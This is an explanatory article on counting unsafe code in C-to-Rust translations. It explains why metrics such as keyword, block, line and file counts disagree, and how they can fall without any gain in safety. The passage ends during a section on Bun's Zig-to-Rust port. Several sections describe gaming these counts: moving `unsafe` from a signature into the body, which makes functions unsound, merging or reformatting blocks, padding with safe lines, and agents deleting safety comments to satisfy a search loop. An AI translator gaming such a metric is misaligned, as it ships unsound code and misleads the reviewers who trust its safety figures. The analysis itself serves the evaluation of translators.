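# Measuring Unsafe Code in Machine-Translated Rust, and How Penalties on It Are Gamed

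## What unsafe code is and why translators are scored on it

Rust is a programming language for low-level software such as operating systems, browsers and network services. Its compiler checks that a program uses memory correctly before the program runs. C and C++ are used for the same kind of software but lack this check, so a C program can read past the end of an array, or write to memory it has already released, without anyone noticing. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that attribute around 70% of the vulnerabilities in large codebases, such as Microsoft's products and Android, to such memory errors. Rewriting old C programs by hand takes experts a long time, so research groups and companies build translators that turn C into Rust automatically.

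In Rust code marked with the keyword `unsafe`, the compiler accepts certain operations whose safety it cannot verify. A translator that uses the keyword freely can convert a C program to Rust nearly line for line, including its memory errors. The output compiles and passes the old tests, but it is about as dangerous as the original C. People who build and compare translators therefore count the unsafe code in the output. They count it in many ways, the counts often disagree, and some changes lower a count without making the program any safer.

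### What safe Rust guarantees

Safe Rust is Rust written without the `unsafe` keyword. Every value has one owner, and other parts of the program borrow the value through references. While a reference that permits writing is in use, no other reference to the same value can be used. A reference also cannot outlive the value it refers to. The compiler's borrow checker enforces these rules, and a program that breaks them does not compile.

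In return, the programmer gets a guarantee, stated in the Rust documentation's *How Safe and Unsafe Interact*: "No matter what, Safe Rust can't cause Undefined Behavior." Undefined behaviour is program behaviour for which the language gives no guarantees. The Rust documentation's *Behavior considered undefined* lists its forms, among them data races (threads using the same memory at once without coordination, at least one of them writing), writes to immutable memory, and invalid values, such as a `bool` that is neither true nor false. The compiler assumes that every value in a running program is valid, so one violation can affect code far from where it occurs. Undefined behaviour in a C function that a Rust program calls makes the behaviour of the whole program undefined, including its Rust code. The list is not final, since Rust has no formal model of what unsafe code may do and its developers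 reserve the right to change the entries.

The guarantee does not make a program correct. Rustmax's *Behavior not considered unsafe*, a copy of a chapter from Rust's reference manual, lists integer overflow and logic errors as outside the guarantee. A safe program can still compute the wrong total, run forever, or panic (stop in a controlled way on an error). Indexing past the end of an array causes a panic in safe Rust, whereas C would read whatever is in memory there.

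### Unsafe operations, functions and blocks

The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust*, a chapter of the language's introductory textbook, names five things a programmer can do only in an unsafe context:

- dereference a raw pointer, that is, read or write the memory it points to;
- call an unsafe function;
- read or write a mutable static variable, Rust's version of a C global;
- access a field of a union, a type that stores one of several kinds of data in the same bytes;
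- implement an unsafe trait, a set of methods with conditions the compiler cannot check.

The fuller official list, in the Rust documentation's *Unsafety*, adds rarer cases, such as declaring a block of functions from another language.

In translated C, the first two matter most. A raw pointer (`*const T` or `*mut T`) is a C-style pointer. It may be null, it may share its target with other pointers, and it may dangle, which means that not all of the bytes it points to belong to the same live allocation. Creating a raw pointer is safe and only dereferencing it needs an unsafe context, so a file can contain many raw pointers and no unsafe code. Moving a raw pointer along an array with the method `add` also needs an unsafe context, because the new position must stay inside the allocation and the compiler cannot check that it does. `add` is therefore an unsafe function. Calls to foreign functions,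 usually written in C, also come under the second item because the compiler cannot check them either. Rust's other checks still apply in unsafe code, including the borrow checker's checks on references.

The `unsafe` keyword has two main uses. On a function, it gives the caller a duty. For example, the standard library's `get_unchecked` fetches an array element without checking the index, so its caller must make sure the index is within bounds. On a block, it marks the programmer's assertion that the duties of every operation inside have been met. The Rust documentation's *The unsafe keyword* describes the two uses as logical duals, because unsafe functions define proof obligations and unsafe blocks discharge them. By default, the whole body of an unsafe function also works as an unsafe block. This matters for counting, because a programmer who writes the word once, in the signature, may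 perform any number of unsafe operations in the body. An optional compiler check, `unsafe_op_in_unsafe_fn`, flags unsafe operations in such functions that aren't inside explicit blocks.

The `unsafe` keyword makes the programmer, rather than the compiler, responsible for proving that code is safe. Unsafe code can still be correct. The compiler rejects any code it cannot prove safe, including some correct code, and it cannot prove the safety of some tasks at all, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library. Much of Rust's own standard library uses unsafe code internally.

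Such code is acceptable if its interface is sound, meaning that no code without `unsafe` can cause undefined behaviour by using it. The Rust Book's example is `split_at_mut`, which takes a slice (a view of a run of array elements) and an index, and returns the parts before and after the index as two separately writable slices. The borrow checker rejects the obvious implementation, which borrows one slice as writable twice, because it cannot establish that the halves do not overlap. The working version asserts that the index is no greater than the slice's length, then builds the two halves from a raw pointer in an unsafe block. The function is not marked `unsafe`, so safe code can call it with any index, and an index that is too large causes a panic. Without the assertion, safe code could obtain a slice that runs past the end of the array, and the function would be unsound even though it contained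 the same amount of unsafe code.

Soundness also depends on code outside the unsafe block. In an example from Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* for Rust, a type holds a raw pointer in a private field, and one of its methods dereferences the pointer without checking it. This is sound as long as the other functions in the module only ever store a valid pointer there. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (Rao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore judges the soundness of a data structure or module as a whole, by what its public functions allow. If a programmer cannot wrap an operation soundly, Microsoft's guidelines require them, without exception, to expose it as an unsafe function and document what the caller has to ensure.

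### Why C2Rust's output is almost wholly unsafe

C2Rust, a transpiler from the companies Immunant and Galois, is a common point of comparison for newer translators. It converts C source to Rust source by fixed rules. Immunant's *C2Rust* page describes the output as "unsafe Rust code that closely mirrors the input C code" and gives preserving functionality as the primary goal, so a project's test suite should still pass after translation.

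The developers' slides from RustConf (2018) show a small C function beside its Rust translation. The C function allocates a buffer with `malloc`, the C library's memory allocator, and returns a pointer to it. The Rust function opens with `pub unsafe extern "C" fn`, returns a `*mut buffer_t`, and still gets its memory from `malloc`.

Both features follow from what C source contains. A Rust reference depends on who owns a value, how long it lives, and whether anyone else may write to it in the meantime. A C pointer type records none of this, and a translator that works on syntax alone does not try to recover it, so every C pointer becomes a raw pointer and every dereference of one becomes an unsafe operation. Calls into the C library remain calls to foreign functions. Even calls between translated files go through C's calling interface rather than ordinary Rust modules. Because C2Rust marks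 every function from the C program unsafe, a call from one translated function to another is also an unsafe operation, whatever the called function does.

Emre, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *Translating C to Safer Rust*, measured C2Rust's output on 12 open-source programs, from a small text parser to the XML library libxml2. The programs had 366,001 lines of C, which became 650,219 lines of Rust. Of the 5,292 functions in the Rust versions, 5,210 were unsafe, and the other 82 were helpers that C2Rust had generated. The most common unsafe operation was dereferencing a raw pointer, which occurred 76,416 times. It was followed by 9,119 uses of mutable or external globals and 7,489 calls to external functions or through function pointers. There were another 280 direct calls to `malloc` and `free`.

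Emre and colleagues then traced why each function was unsafe, with each function inheriting the causes of any function it called. Raw dereferences were the sole cause in only 790 functions, so a tool that removed only these would have left most of the program unsafe. Of the functions that C2Rust had marked unsafe, 6% contained no unsafe behaviour. Emre and colleagues concede that twelve programs are a small sample, but nearly all the functions were marked unsafe more because of C2Rust's rules than because of the choice of programs.

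Its makers present this output as a first step. According to Galois' *C2Rust* page, the state of the art is to run the tool and then have an expert team finish the migration. In its list of projects, Immunant now describes the video decoder rav1d, which began as C2Rust output, as "fully safe". It describes unsafe-libyaml, which the popular package serde_yaml depends on, as still "fully unsafe".

The basic argument for scoring translators on unsafe code is that a translation that stops at entirely unsafe Rust, sidestepping the borrow checker, brings no additional safety. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) makes this point. The TRACTOR programme, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, aims to automate the translation of legacy C into Rust of the quality a skilled Rust developer would write, and so to eliminate the memory-safety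 vulnerabilities of the originals. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the programme's translators for correct function, safety, idiomatic style and speed. To assess safety, it counts unsafe operations with a modified Rust compiler.

### A small function to count

The following function resembles C2Rust's output but is tidier. It adds up `n` integers starting at address `p`, sets each to zero, and returns the sum.

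```rust
unsafe fn take(p: *mut i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut s = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        s += *p.add(i);
        *p.add(i) = 0;
    }
    s
}
```

In each iteration of the loop, `p.add(i)` computes the address of the integer at position `i`, and the asterisk in front of it dereferences that address, first to read and then to write.

Nothing in `take` is wrong as long as the caller keeps to certain conditions. The pointer `p` must be properly aligned and point to at least `n` initialised integers in one live allocation, and no other code may use those integers during the call. The compiler checks none of this. Two failures are easy to picture. Suppose the caller has already freed the array, so that `p` dangles: `take` then reads memory that may now belong to another part of the program, and writes zeros over it. Or suppose `n` is too large, say 6 for an array of five integers.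 The last round adds the four bytes after the array to the sum and then wipes them. A test that looks only at the returned number may well pass all the same, if those bytes happened to hold zero. (The sum can also grow too large for an `i32`, but overflow of that sort is possible in safe Rust too.)

### The counts and what people use them for

The counts fall into a few families, which can give the same function different values, as `take` shows. The simplest counts the `unsafe` keyword, or the blocks, functions or files that contain it; `take` has one `unsafe`. A second family counts the lines in unsafe code, or their share of all lines, and the body of `take` has six. Pointer counts cover raw-pointer declarations, of which `take` has one (`*mut i32`), and dereferences, of which it has two. Call counts cover unsafe call sites, here the two calls to `add`, and a related count covers type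 casts, of which `take` has none. The operation count includes every operation for which the compiler requires an unsafe context, so the two dereferences and two calls in `take` give four. The families can also change independently, as *ENCRUST* (2026) observes of the counts it uses. A tool may eliminate unsafe blocks but leave the raw-pointer declarations, or remove dereferences without removing the unsafe block around them.

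Papers use the counts mainly for comparison. *ENCRUST* adopts five counts from an earlier tool, C2SaferRust, so that readers can compare the two tools' results. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) reports zero raw-pointer declarations, dereferences and unsafe lines for its translator on each of eight projects, where C2Rust left between 201 and 6,168 declarations and between 23 and 3,315 dereferences per project. Zero is the easiest result to interpret, provided the count covers every file that matters. Intermediate values are harder to interpret. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (2026), mostly a study of running speed, started from Rust in which 99.8% of functions were unsafe and reduced the share to 60.5%. It counts raw-pointer dereferences separately, and the optimisation stage that followed the first rewrite cut them by only 10%. Other papers use different units, so their figures cannot simply go into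 one table. *AdaTrans* (2026) gives the percentage of files with at least one unsafe block and the percentage of lines inside such blocks, while *Beyond Source Code* (2026) counts blocks, lines and type casts with an analyser built on the compiler's internals.

A translator can also receive a count of unsafe code while it works. Many recent translators are agents, language models that edit files, run tools and read the results in a loop. The agents of RustPrint, the system in *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026), have a tool that searches every Rust file for the word "unsafe" and returns the number of occurrences per file. They call it after edits to measure their progress and find the files that most need redesign. *His2Trans* (2026) likewise feeds information on unsafe code back to its agents, together with compiler errors and checks of behaviour, in a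 last round of refinement over the whole project. A count used this way influences how the agent writes the program, in addition to describing the finished result.

A stricter use of the unsafe count is as a gate, which blocks any output whose count is too high. Rust has a built-in gate. The line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a codebase makes the compiler reject any unsafe code there. *Req2Rust* (2026), a C++ translator, has something close to a gate. It passes each project through a compiler validator, a semantic validator and an unsafe-reduction validator, though it describes all three as ways to refine the code. When its developers tested the parts separately, the unsafe-reduction step lowered the amount of unsafe code and did not change the test pass rate. This result is encouraging but limited, because a test can miss a memory error, as the `n` of 6 above shows.

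The last use is an unsafe-code penalty in training, which lowers the reward a model receives when its translation contains unsafe code. This use is still mostly hypothetical. Neither the reward that Luo and colleagues use nor the one in Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, has a term for unsafe code.

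## Counting unsafe keywords, blocks and functions

The simplest counts are based on the `unsafe` keyword. A tool can look for it in the source text, the parser's syntax tree, or the compiler's internal representation. These three methods can give different totals for the same code.

### Searching the text

RustPrint's agents count unsafe code with a text search. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* shows the counter's code, which searches one crate (Rust's unit of compilation) at a time and counts matches of the pattern `\bunsafe\b`. Each `\b` matches a word boundary, so the pattern finds "unsafe" only where no letter, digit or underscore is next to it.

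The names of compiler checks therefore add nothing to the count. For example, the pattern does not match `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, the line that bans unsafe code, because an underscore follows `unsafe`. The tool does count matches in comments and text strings, because it searches the raw text. A file of entirely safe Rust with the comment "replaces the unsafe C version" scores one. The tool also reports every match as an "unsafe block", so it would report one block for `take`, which has an unsafe signature but no unsafe block.

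These errors would hardly matter in a rough progress measure, but the agents act on the number. In the paper's pseudocode, the agent keeps translating a crate until it compiles and the search finds nothing. The written instructions are looser and let the agent keep unsafe code where it has no better solution. Under the stricter rule, a single comment can keep the loop running, and the easiest fix is to delete it. Such comments are often useful, though. Rust programmers customarily explain next to unsafe code why it is correct or what a caller must ensure, and a comment such as "unsafe if `n` exceeds the array" adds one to the count.

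### Using a parser or the compiler

A parser avoids these mistakes. In a syntax tree, comments are separate from code, and an unsafe function is a different kind of node from an unsafe block. A counter can then report the two separately, giving one unsafe function and no unsafe blocks for `take`. But the tree shows the code before the compiler expands macros (shorthand that generates further code), so the total can leave out unsafe code that a macro generates.

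*Beyond Source Code* counts `unsafe` blocks at a later stage, using an analyser that goes through the compiler's High-Level Intermediate Representation. The compiler builds this tree after expanding macros and working out what each name refers to, so code must get through those stages before it can be counted. The tree also omits anything that the build settings leave out, such as a function meant only for Windows.

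Requiring translated code to compile also guards against misleadingly low counts of unsafe code. The RustPrint paper compares its system with several baselines, including a language-model translator called Self-Repair. When Self-Repair ran on GPT-5.4, 99.19% of its public interfaces and 97.71% of its files contained no unsafe code, but none of its eight translated repositories compiled. Because the compiler had not accepted these programs, the absence of the keyword is very little evidence of their safety, and getting them to compile might have required unsafe code.

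*Beyond Source Code* used its count to test whether a model writes less unsafe code when it does not see the C source. GPT-5.2 translated 285 short programs from programming contests in three ways, using the C code, a written description of what the program does, or both. The translations contained 82 unsafe blocks when made from the C code alone, 14 from the description alone, and 22 from both, or about 4.4, 0.8 and 1.2 blocks per thousand lines of the original C. The difference between 14 and 22 was not statistically significant, but both were significantly below 82. The paper suggests that a model copies C's low-level style when it sees the C code.

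The study did not count unsafe functions, so `take` would add nothing to the block total. A Rust program starts in `main`, which cannot be unsafe, so it needs at least one unsafe block to reach its unsafe functions, but a program with a thousand unsafe functions could in theory have only one such block. This may matter little for short contest programs, but for C2Rust's output, where nearly every function is unsafe, a block count alone would be close to meaningless.

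### The share of files with unsafe code

Some papers report the percentage of files that contain at least one unsafe block. This measure is easy to understand, but on small programs it soon falls so low that there is little room for improvement. *AdaTrans* tested its translator on 104 LeetCode contest problems, each a single C file. C2Rust's output had unsafe blocks in 100% of the files. The figure was 1.19% for AdaTrans, which repairs a model's translation over up to 20 rounds using compiler errors and test results, and 1.05% for a plain prompt to the same model, GPT-4o mini, without repairs.

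The 1.19% is an average over three runs, and in each run the rate came from exactly one file. AdaTrans calculates the rate only over programs that passed its tests, which numbered 88, 83 and 82. One file is therefore 1.14%, 1.20% or 1.22% of the total, and the next lower possible rate is zero. The gap of 0.14 percentage points between AdaTrans and the plain prompt is far smaller than the effect of a single program on the rate in one run.

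*AdaTrans* credits the near absence of unsafe code to its method of retrieving repair advice for ownership errors. The plain prompt produced about as little unsafe code without that advice, so the choice of programs is a better explanation. Solutions to contest problems mostly read input, calculate a result and print it, which safe Rust handles easily. The recurring exception was a problem whose C solution kept lookup tables in global variables, which the model copied as mutable statics. The two methods clearly differed in correctness, with AdaTrans solving 81.09% of the problems on average and a single attempt with the plain prompt solving 25.18%.

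The file share can vary more on larger programs, but it can rank translators differently from other measures. The RustPrint paper reports it for eight repositories of 11,000 to 84,000 lines, along with the share of public interfaces that do not require `unsafe`. With the model Kimi K2, Self-Repair scored slightly higher than another translator, EvoC2Rust, on interfaces (95.72% against 94.79%) but much lower on files (84.92% against 96.60%).

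The file share also depends on how a programmer divides the code. Suppose a project has ten files with one unsafe block each, a rate of 100%. Moving the ten blocks into helper functions in one new file lowers the rate to one in eleven, or 9%, with every unsafe operation still in place. The move helps reviewers, who can then find all the unsafe code in one place. But the rate falls only if the helpers are not marked `unsafe`, because otherwise each of the ten files needs an unsafe block to call them. Whether the program is any safer depends on whether the helpers are sound, meaning that safe code cannot cause undefined behavior by calling them.

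### Merging and splitting blocks

A block count depends heavily on where the programmer puts the braces. Suppose the compiler check that demands explicit blocks inside unsafe functions is on. The loop in `take` could then have one block per line:

```rust
for i in 0..n {
    s += unsafe { *p.add(i) };
    unsafe { *p.add(i) = 0 };
}
```

This version has two blocks, which cover two lines and contain the same four unsafe operations as the original. A single block around the loop also satisfies the compiler:

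```rust
unsafe {
    for i in 0..n {
        s += *p.add(i);
        *p.add(i) = 0;
    }
}
```

There is now one block instead of two, but the covered lines have risen from two to the loop's four (six with the lines that hold the block's own braces). There are still four operations. The program behaves exactly as before, including when `p` dangles or `n` is too large. The code is now slightly harder to maintain because the whole loop is an unsafe context. If someone later adds another unsafe operation to the loop, the compiler will accept it without a new `unsafe` that a reviewer might notice.

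Merging unsafe blocks makes the average block longer, so readers can check for it when a paper reports covered lines as well as blocks. In *Beyond Source Code*, translations from C code had 82 blocks averaging about four lines, and translations from descriptions had 14 averaging one. Merging cannot explain this fall in the number of blocks, because it would have made them longer.

Clippy, Rust's official linter (a tool that flags questionable code), has an optional rule that pushes programmers towards more blocks. The rule, `multiple_unsafe_ops_per_block`, warns about any unsafe block that contains more than one unsafe operation. Its purpose is to make programmers justify each operation separately. Even the two-block version of the loop breaks it, because each block both calls `add` and dereferences the result. A version that satisfies the rule needs four blocks:

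```rust
for i in 0..n {
    let a = unsafe { p.add(i) };
    s += unsafe { *a };
    let b = unsafe { p.add(i) };
    unsafe { *b = 0 };
}
```

Following this rule would worsen the score of a translator judged by its block count, although the code would be no more dangerous and would be easier to review. If a project follows the rule everywhere and has no superfluous blocks, its block count equals the number of unsafe operations inside blocks, and merging blocks can no longer lower it. Translation studies can't assume that projects follow the rule, because it belongs to Clippy's "restriction" group, which Clippy's documentation advises against enabling by default. *Beyond Source Code* excluded the whole group from its Clippy measurements.

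### Moving unsafe from the signature to the body

A programmer can lower the count of unsafe functions by deleting `unsafe` from a signature and putting a block in the body:

```rust
fn take(p: *mut i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut s = 0;
    unsafe {
        for i in 0..n {
            s += *p.add(i);
            *p.add(i) = 0;
        }
    }
    s
}
```

The number of unsafe functions falls from one to zero, but the body still performs the same four operations. Merging blocks leaves the risk unchanged, whereas this change increases it. Previously, a caller had to write `unsafe` and so accept responsibility for the pointer and the length. The function is now unsound, because any safe code can call `take` with a null pointer, or with a length of 6 for an array of five integers, without a compiler error.

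The change also lowers counts elsewhere. Calling `take` is no longer an unsafe operation, so its callers may be able to drop their own `unsafe` blocks and markers. Unsafe functions constantly call one another in C2Rust's output, so a few such edits can allow similar ones across a large part of the program.

Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues (2026), in *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust*, found this rewrite in the output of an existing translator. They studied seven programs from GNU coreutils, the basic command-line utilities of the GNU operating system, among them `cat`, `head` and `pwd`. For each program they compared four Rust versions:

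- C2Rust's output;
- the output of C2SaferRust, which has a language model rewrite C2Rust's code in small pieces;
- the output of TranslationGym, which has a model translate the C directly, one function at a time;
- a version written by experienced Rust developers.

They collected warnings from Clippy and from GPT-4o, sorted them into 18 categories of quality problem, and compared selected functions by hand.

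One of these functions, `dot_or_dotdot`, checks whether a file name is `.` or `..`. C2Rust's version is an unsafe function that reads the characters through a raw pointer. C2SaferRust's version drops `unsafe` from the signature but still takes a raw pointer. Inside an unsafe block, it passes the pointer to `CStr::from_ptr`, a standard library function that reads a C string. That function is unsafe because the pointer must be valid and the string must end in a zero byte. Nothing in `dot_or_dotdot` checks either condition, and callers can no longer tell from its signature that there are conditions to meet. Tadesse and colleagues conclude that the rewrite hides the risk from the caller and violates Rust's safety principle.

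For this function, unsafe functions fall from one to zero and unsafe operations from six to one, while unsafe blocks rise from zero to one. Despite these mostly lower counts, the new version can read further out of bounds than the old if a caller passes a string with no zero byte. The old version reads at most three characters of the name, whereas `CStr::from_ptr` reads until it finds a zero byte.

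C2Rust translates a second function in the study, `set_program_name`, as one unsafe function with no unsafe blocks. C2SaferRust's version is an ordinary function with four unsafe blocks, so the number of unsafe functions falls from one to zero while the number of `unsafe` keywords rises from one to four. All the static counts include two blocks that can never run in the code as printed, because they depend on finding a slash in text that starts after the last slash. The translation also omits the C program's step of stripping a prefix from certain program names.

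These examples were hand-picked, partly because they had attracted warnings, so they don't show how often C2SaferRust makes this change. The study's overall comparison suggests that the rewriting achieved little, since neither Clippy's warnings nor GPT-4o's differed significantly between C2Rust and C2SaferRust. But with only seven programs, a statistical test can easily miss a real difference.

Tadesse and colleagues recommend that translators keep `unsafe` on a function unless it fully encapsulates the unsafe operation, and that they add safety comments where they wrap unsafe code. A translator can automate part of this advice with the Clippy rule `not_unsafe_ptr_arg_deref`, which flags functions that dereference a raw-pointer parameter without being marked `unsafe`. The rule covers only public functions, so it doesn't check `dot_or_dotdot`, which is private.

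### When a fall in unsafe functions is real

*Where Does the Performance Go?* describes a more careful way to lower the count. Its system, PerfR, prepares C2Rust's output before optimising its speed. It first tries to replace raw pointer accesses with references and slices. It then keeps the `unsafe` marker on a function if callers must meet a condition that the function cannot establish itself, such as the validity of a raw pointer. Otherwise it removes the marker, puts local `unsafe` blocks around any remaining unsafe operations, and deletes blocks that the compiler reports as unnecessary.

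Tadesse and colleagues recommend essentially this rule. Some of the markers that PerfR removes may never have been needed, like those on the 6% of functions in Emre and colleagues' sample that contained no unsafe behaviour.

It is harder to tell whether PerfR applied its rule correctly to the rest. PerfR validates each change by running the program on generated inputs and comparing the outputs with those of the original C2Rust translation. This can reveal that a change broke the program, but not that it made a function unsound. The version of `take` with the safe signature would pass every such test as long as the program's existing callers give it valid pointers. PerfR also discards any input on which the original translation fails or gives varying outputs. That makes sense for a study of speed, which needs stable reference results, but crashes and varying outputs are also common symptoms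 of memory errors.

The parameters of the functions that lost their marker would be better evidence. If a function used to take a raw pointer and now takes a slice, the compiler enforces the conditions that callers previously had to meet on their own. For `take`, such a change looks like this:

```rust
fn take(xs: &mut [i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut s = 0;
    for x in xs {
        s += *x;
        *x = 0;
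    }
    s
}
```

A slice carries its own length, and the borrow checker ensures that the array still exists and that nothing else uses it during the call. The asterisks now dereference references, which is safe. A caller that has only a raw pointer must still build the slice in an unsafe block, so some of the risk may move to the callers, where it stays visible. The table compares all versions of `take`, counting only the code inside the function.

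| Version of `take` | Word `unsafe` | Unsafe functions | Unsafe blocks | Unsafe operations | Can safe code pass a bad pointer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | No |
| One block per line | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | No |
| One block around the loop | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | No |
| One operation per block | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Safe signature, block in the body | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Slice parameter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

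The last two versions both have zero unsafe functions, although one is unsound and the other needs no unsafe code. A paper that reports a fall in unsafe functions could therefore also report how many of the functions that lost their `unsafe` marker still contain unsafe blocks, and how many of those still take raw pointers. Functions that contain unsafe blocks but don't take raw pointers would also need checking, because a function can get a raw pointer from a global variable or a struct field.

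The RustPrint paper's figures show why this breakdown matters. In translations by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 99.09% of public interfaces did not require `unsafe`, but only 91.10% of files had no unsafe blocks. Much of the remaining unsafe code must therefore be behind signatures that look safe, or in private functions. Good Rust libraries are written this way, but a translator that hides its unsafe functions would produce the same pattern, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from these percentages alone.

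Tests with deliberately bad arguments could catch functions that are unsound despite their safe signatures. For each function that has lost its `unsafe` marker, a tester can write a short program without `unsafe` that passes a null pointer, a pointer to freed memory or an excessive length, and run it in Miri, a Rust interpreter that detects many kinds of undefined behaviour. The version of `take` with a safe signature and a raw pointer would fail immediately. A function that passes may still be unsound, because the tester may not have tried the call that breaks it.

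## Counting unsafe lines and their share of the code

A block count gives the same weight to a block of one line and a block of 300. Counting lines accounts for block size and measures how much of a program is code where the compiler accepts unsafe operations. Papers often divide the number of unsafe lines by the length of the program to get a share or a density, but the definitions of both quantities vary between papers.

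### Which lines count

The choice with the largest effect is whether to include the bodies of unsafe functions. *C2SAFERRUST* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025), which presents the tool of the same name, counts every line inside an unsafe block and treats the body of an unsafe function as such a block. *Beyond Source Code* counts only the lines that explicit unsafe blocks span. The original `take` has six unsafe lines under the first definition and none under the second.

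Counters can also give different totals when unsafe regions are nested. Suppose `take` is an unsafe function with one unsafe block around its loop. Its body now has eight lines, four of them inside the block. A counter that adds the two lengths gets 12, while one that collects line numbers in a set gets eight. *Beyond Source Code* uses a set, so it doesn't count nested blocks twice. Counters can also differ on whether to include the lines with a block's braces.

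The table applies both definitions to the versions of `take` from the previous section. It counts each line once and leaves out the lines with a region's own braces, unless the whole block fits on one line.

| Version of `take` | Lines in unsafe blocks | Lines in unsafe blocks or unsafe functions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 |
| One block per line | 2 | 6 |
| One block around the loop | 4 | 8 |
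| One operation per block | 4 | 8 |
| Safe signature, block in the body | 4 | 4 |
| Slice parameter | 0 | 0 |

Counting only unsafe blocks gives the original, which has four unsafe operations, the same perfect score as the slice version. The wider definition avoids that mistake, but among the versions that score above zero, it gives the best score to the unsound one, which has the safe signature.

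The blocks-only definition can also make a good rewrite look bad. Nitin and colleagues give the example of `simple_cat`, which C2Rust translates as one long unsafe function with a raw pointer and a separate length. C2SaferRust's version takes a slice instead and has unsafe blocks around calls to C functions. The number of unsafe lines drops under the wider definition but rises from zero under the blocks-only one. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026), which describes translating a 12,500-line C codebase, leaves out the raw count of `unsafe` for a similar reason. Porting moves the keyword from function declarations into narrow blocks around calls to C, so the count would penalise correct refactoring.

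*ENCRUST* adopts C2SaferRust's counts but defines unsafe lines as those enclosed in `unsafe{}` blocks. It reports reductions relative to C2Rust's output, where most unsafe code is in unsafe functions, so a count of blocks alone would start near zero. The definition is therefore probably loosely worded, and the counter probably includes the bodies of unsafe functions too.

### How shorter code lowers the count

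C2SaferRust reduced unsafe lines by 18% to 28% in seven GNU coreutils programs, with an average of 24%. In `uniq`, they fell from 6,066 to 4,397.

The starting counts of unsafe lines are almost the same as the total length of each program's functions. `cat` had 166 functions averaging 33.84 lines, or about 5,617 lines in total, and Nitin and colleagues counted 5,625 unsafe lines in it. When nearly every function is unsafe, anything that shortens a function lowers the count. C2Rust's output contains a lot of removable code, such as branches under `if 0 != 0`, which never run. Removing this dead code makes the program easier to read, and Nitin and colleagues list it among C2SaferRust's benefits, but it removes no risk because code that never runs cannot corrupt memory. The 24% includes these deletions as well as lines that became safe.

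The average reduction was only 14% in the functions that the tests ran. This is the better-supported figure because C2SaferRust keeps a rewrite if the program compiles and passes its tests, so a rewritten function that no test runs only has to compile. In `cat`, the tests ran 37 of the 166 functions.

Some tools make unsafe functions longer. Nitin and colleagues found that Laertes and CROWN, two earlier tools that turn raw pointers into references, increased the number of unsafe lines in several programs. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) gives an extreme case. C2Rust's version of one program had 78 raw-pointer dereferences and 706 unsafe lines. Another tool's version reduced the dereferences to 66 but had 1,621 unsafe lines, more than twice as many.

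Formatting alone can change the result too. The block around the loop in `take` covers four lines, but Rust also accepts it on one:

```rust
unsafe { for i in 0..n { s += *p.add(i); *p.add(i) = 0; } }
```

Running Rust's standard formatter, rustfmt, before counting prevents this because it puts each statement on its own line. It does not help when a programmer packs several operations into one short expression.

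### Shares, densities and dilution

*AdaTrans* divides the number of lines inside unsafe blocks by the total number of lines the translator generated. This makes programs of different sizes comparable, but the translator can also lower the share by generating more safe lines.

Suppose a translator turns 1,000 lines of C into 1,000 lines of Rust, 100 of them unsafe, so the unsafe share is 10%. A second translator produces the same 100 unsafe lines but 1,900 safe ones, perhaps because it spells out every case or adds helper functions that nothing calls. Its unsafe share is 5%, half that of the first, with no unsafe code removed. The extra lines may be useful, for example if they are tests, but they don't make the unsafe code any safer.

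Dividing by the length of the original C program resists dilution because translators cannot change the source. By this measure, both translators have 100 unsafe lines per thousand lines of C. *Beyond Source Code* uses this denominator, and its figures also allow division by the length of the Rust output. The same 18,527 lines of C became 27,842 lines of Rust when the model saw the code, 24,226 when it saw only a description, and 23,407 when it saw both.

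| Input to the model | Unsafe lines | Per 1,000 lines of C | Per 1,000 lines of Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| C code | 342 | 18.5 | 12.3 |
| Description | 14 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both | 48 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Translations from code had 24 times as many unsafe lines per line of C as translations from descriptions, but only 21 times as many per line of Rust, because the translations from code were longer. This difference is small and would not change the study's conclusion, but it can be larger elsewhere. In Emre and colleagues' sample, C2Rust's output was 1.8 times as long as the C source, so measuring per line of Rust instead of C nearly halves any density. The project in *From C to Idiomatic Rust* turned 12,500 lines of C into about 10,300 of Rust, so measuring per line of Rust penalises the translation for being concise, by making its density about a fifth higher than it is per line of C.

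The C denominator does not correct errors in the numerator. Putting a loop on one line or deleting dead code lowers the density whatever the denominator. The C denominator is also better suited to comparing translators on one program than to comparing different programs, because C programmers format their code differently too.

A percentage reduction, as in *ENCRUST*, uses the unsafe code in C2Rust's output as its denominator. Padding does not affect this measure, but a bloated starting point makes large reductions easy. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* applies the same idea to narrower features of the code. One of its two measures is

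SAFE% = 100 × (1 − (EX + NM) / (EX₀ + NM₀)),

where EX is the number of `unsafe extern "C" fn` declarations, NM is the number of `#[no_mangle]` annotations (which keep a function's name visible to C code), and the subscript 0 marks the values in C2Rust's output. Extra safe lines leave the result unchanged. However, SAFE% can reach 100 while a program still contains unsafe blocks, and the project's client component still had about 40 of them, down from about 86.

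### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for running, building and testing JavaScript and TypeScript programs. Its original code was in Zig, a low-level language in which programmers manage memory themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator Jarred (2026) describes the translation. Over 11 days in May 2026, up to 64 simultaneous instances of Anthropic's model Claude ported the code and fixed it until the whole test suite passed. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Jarred, so the published figures come from the company whose model wrote the code.

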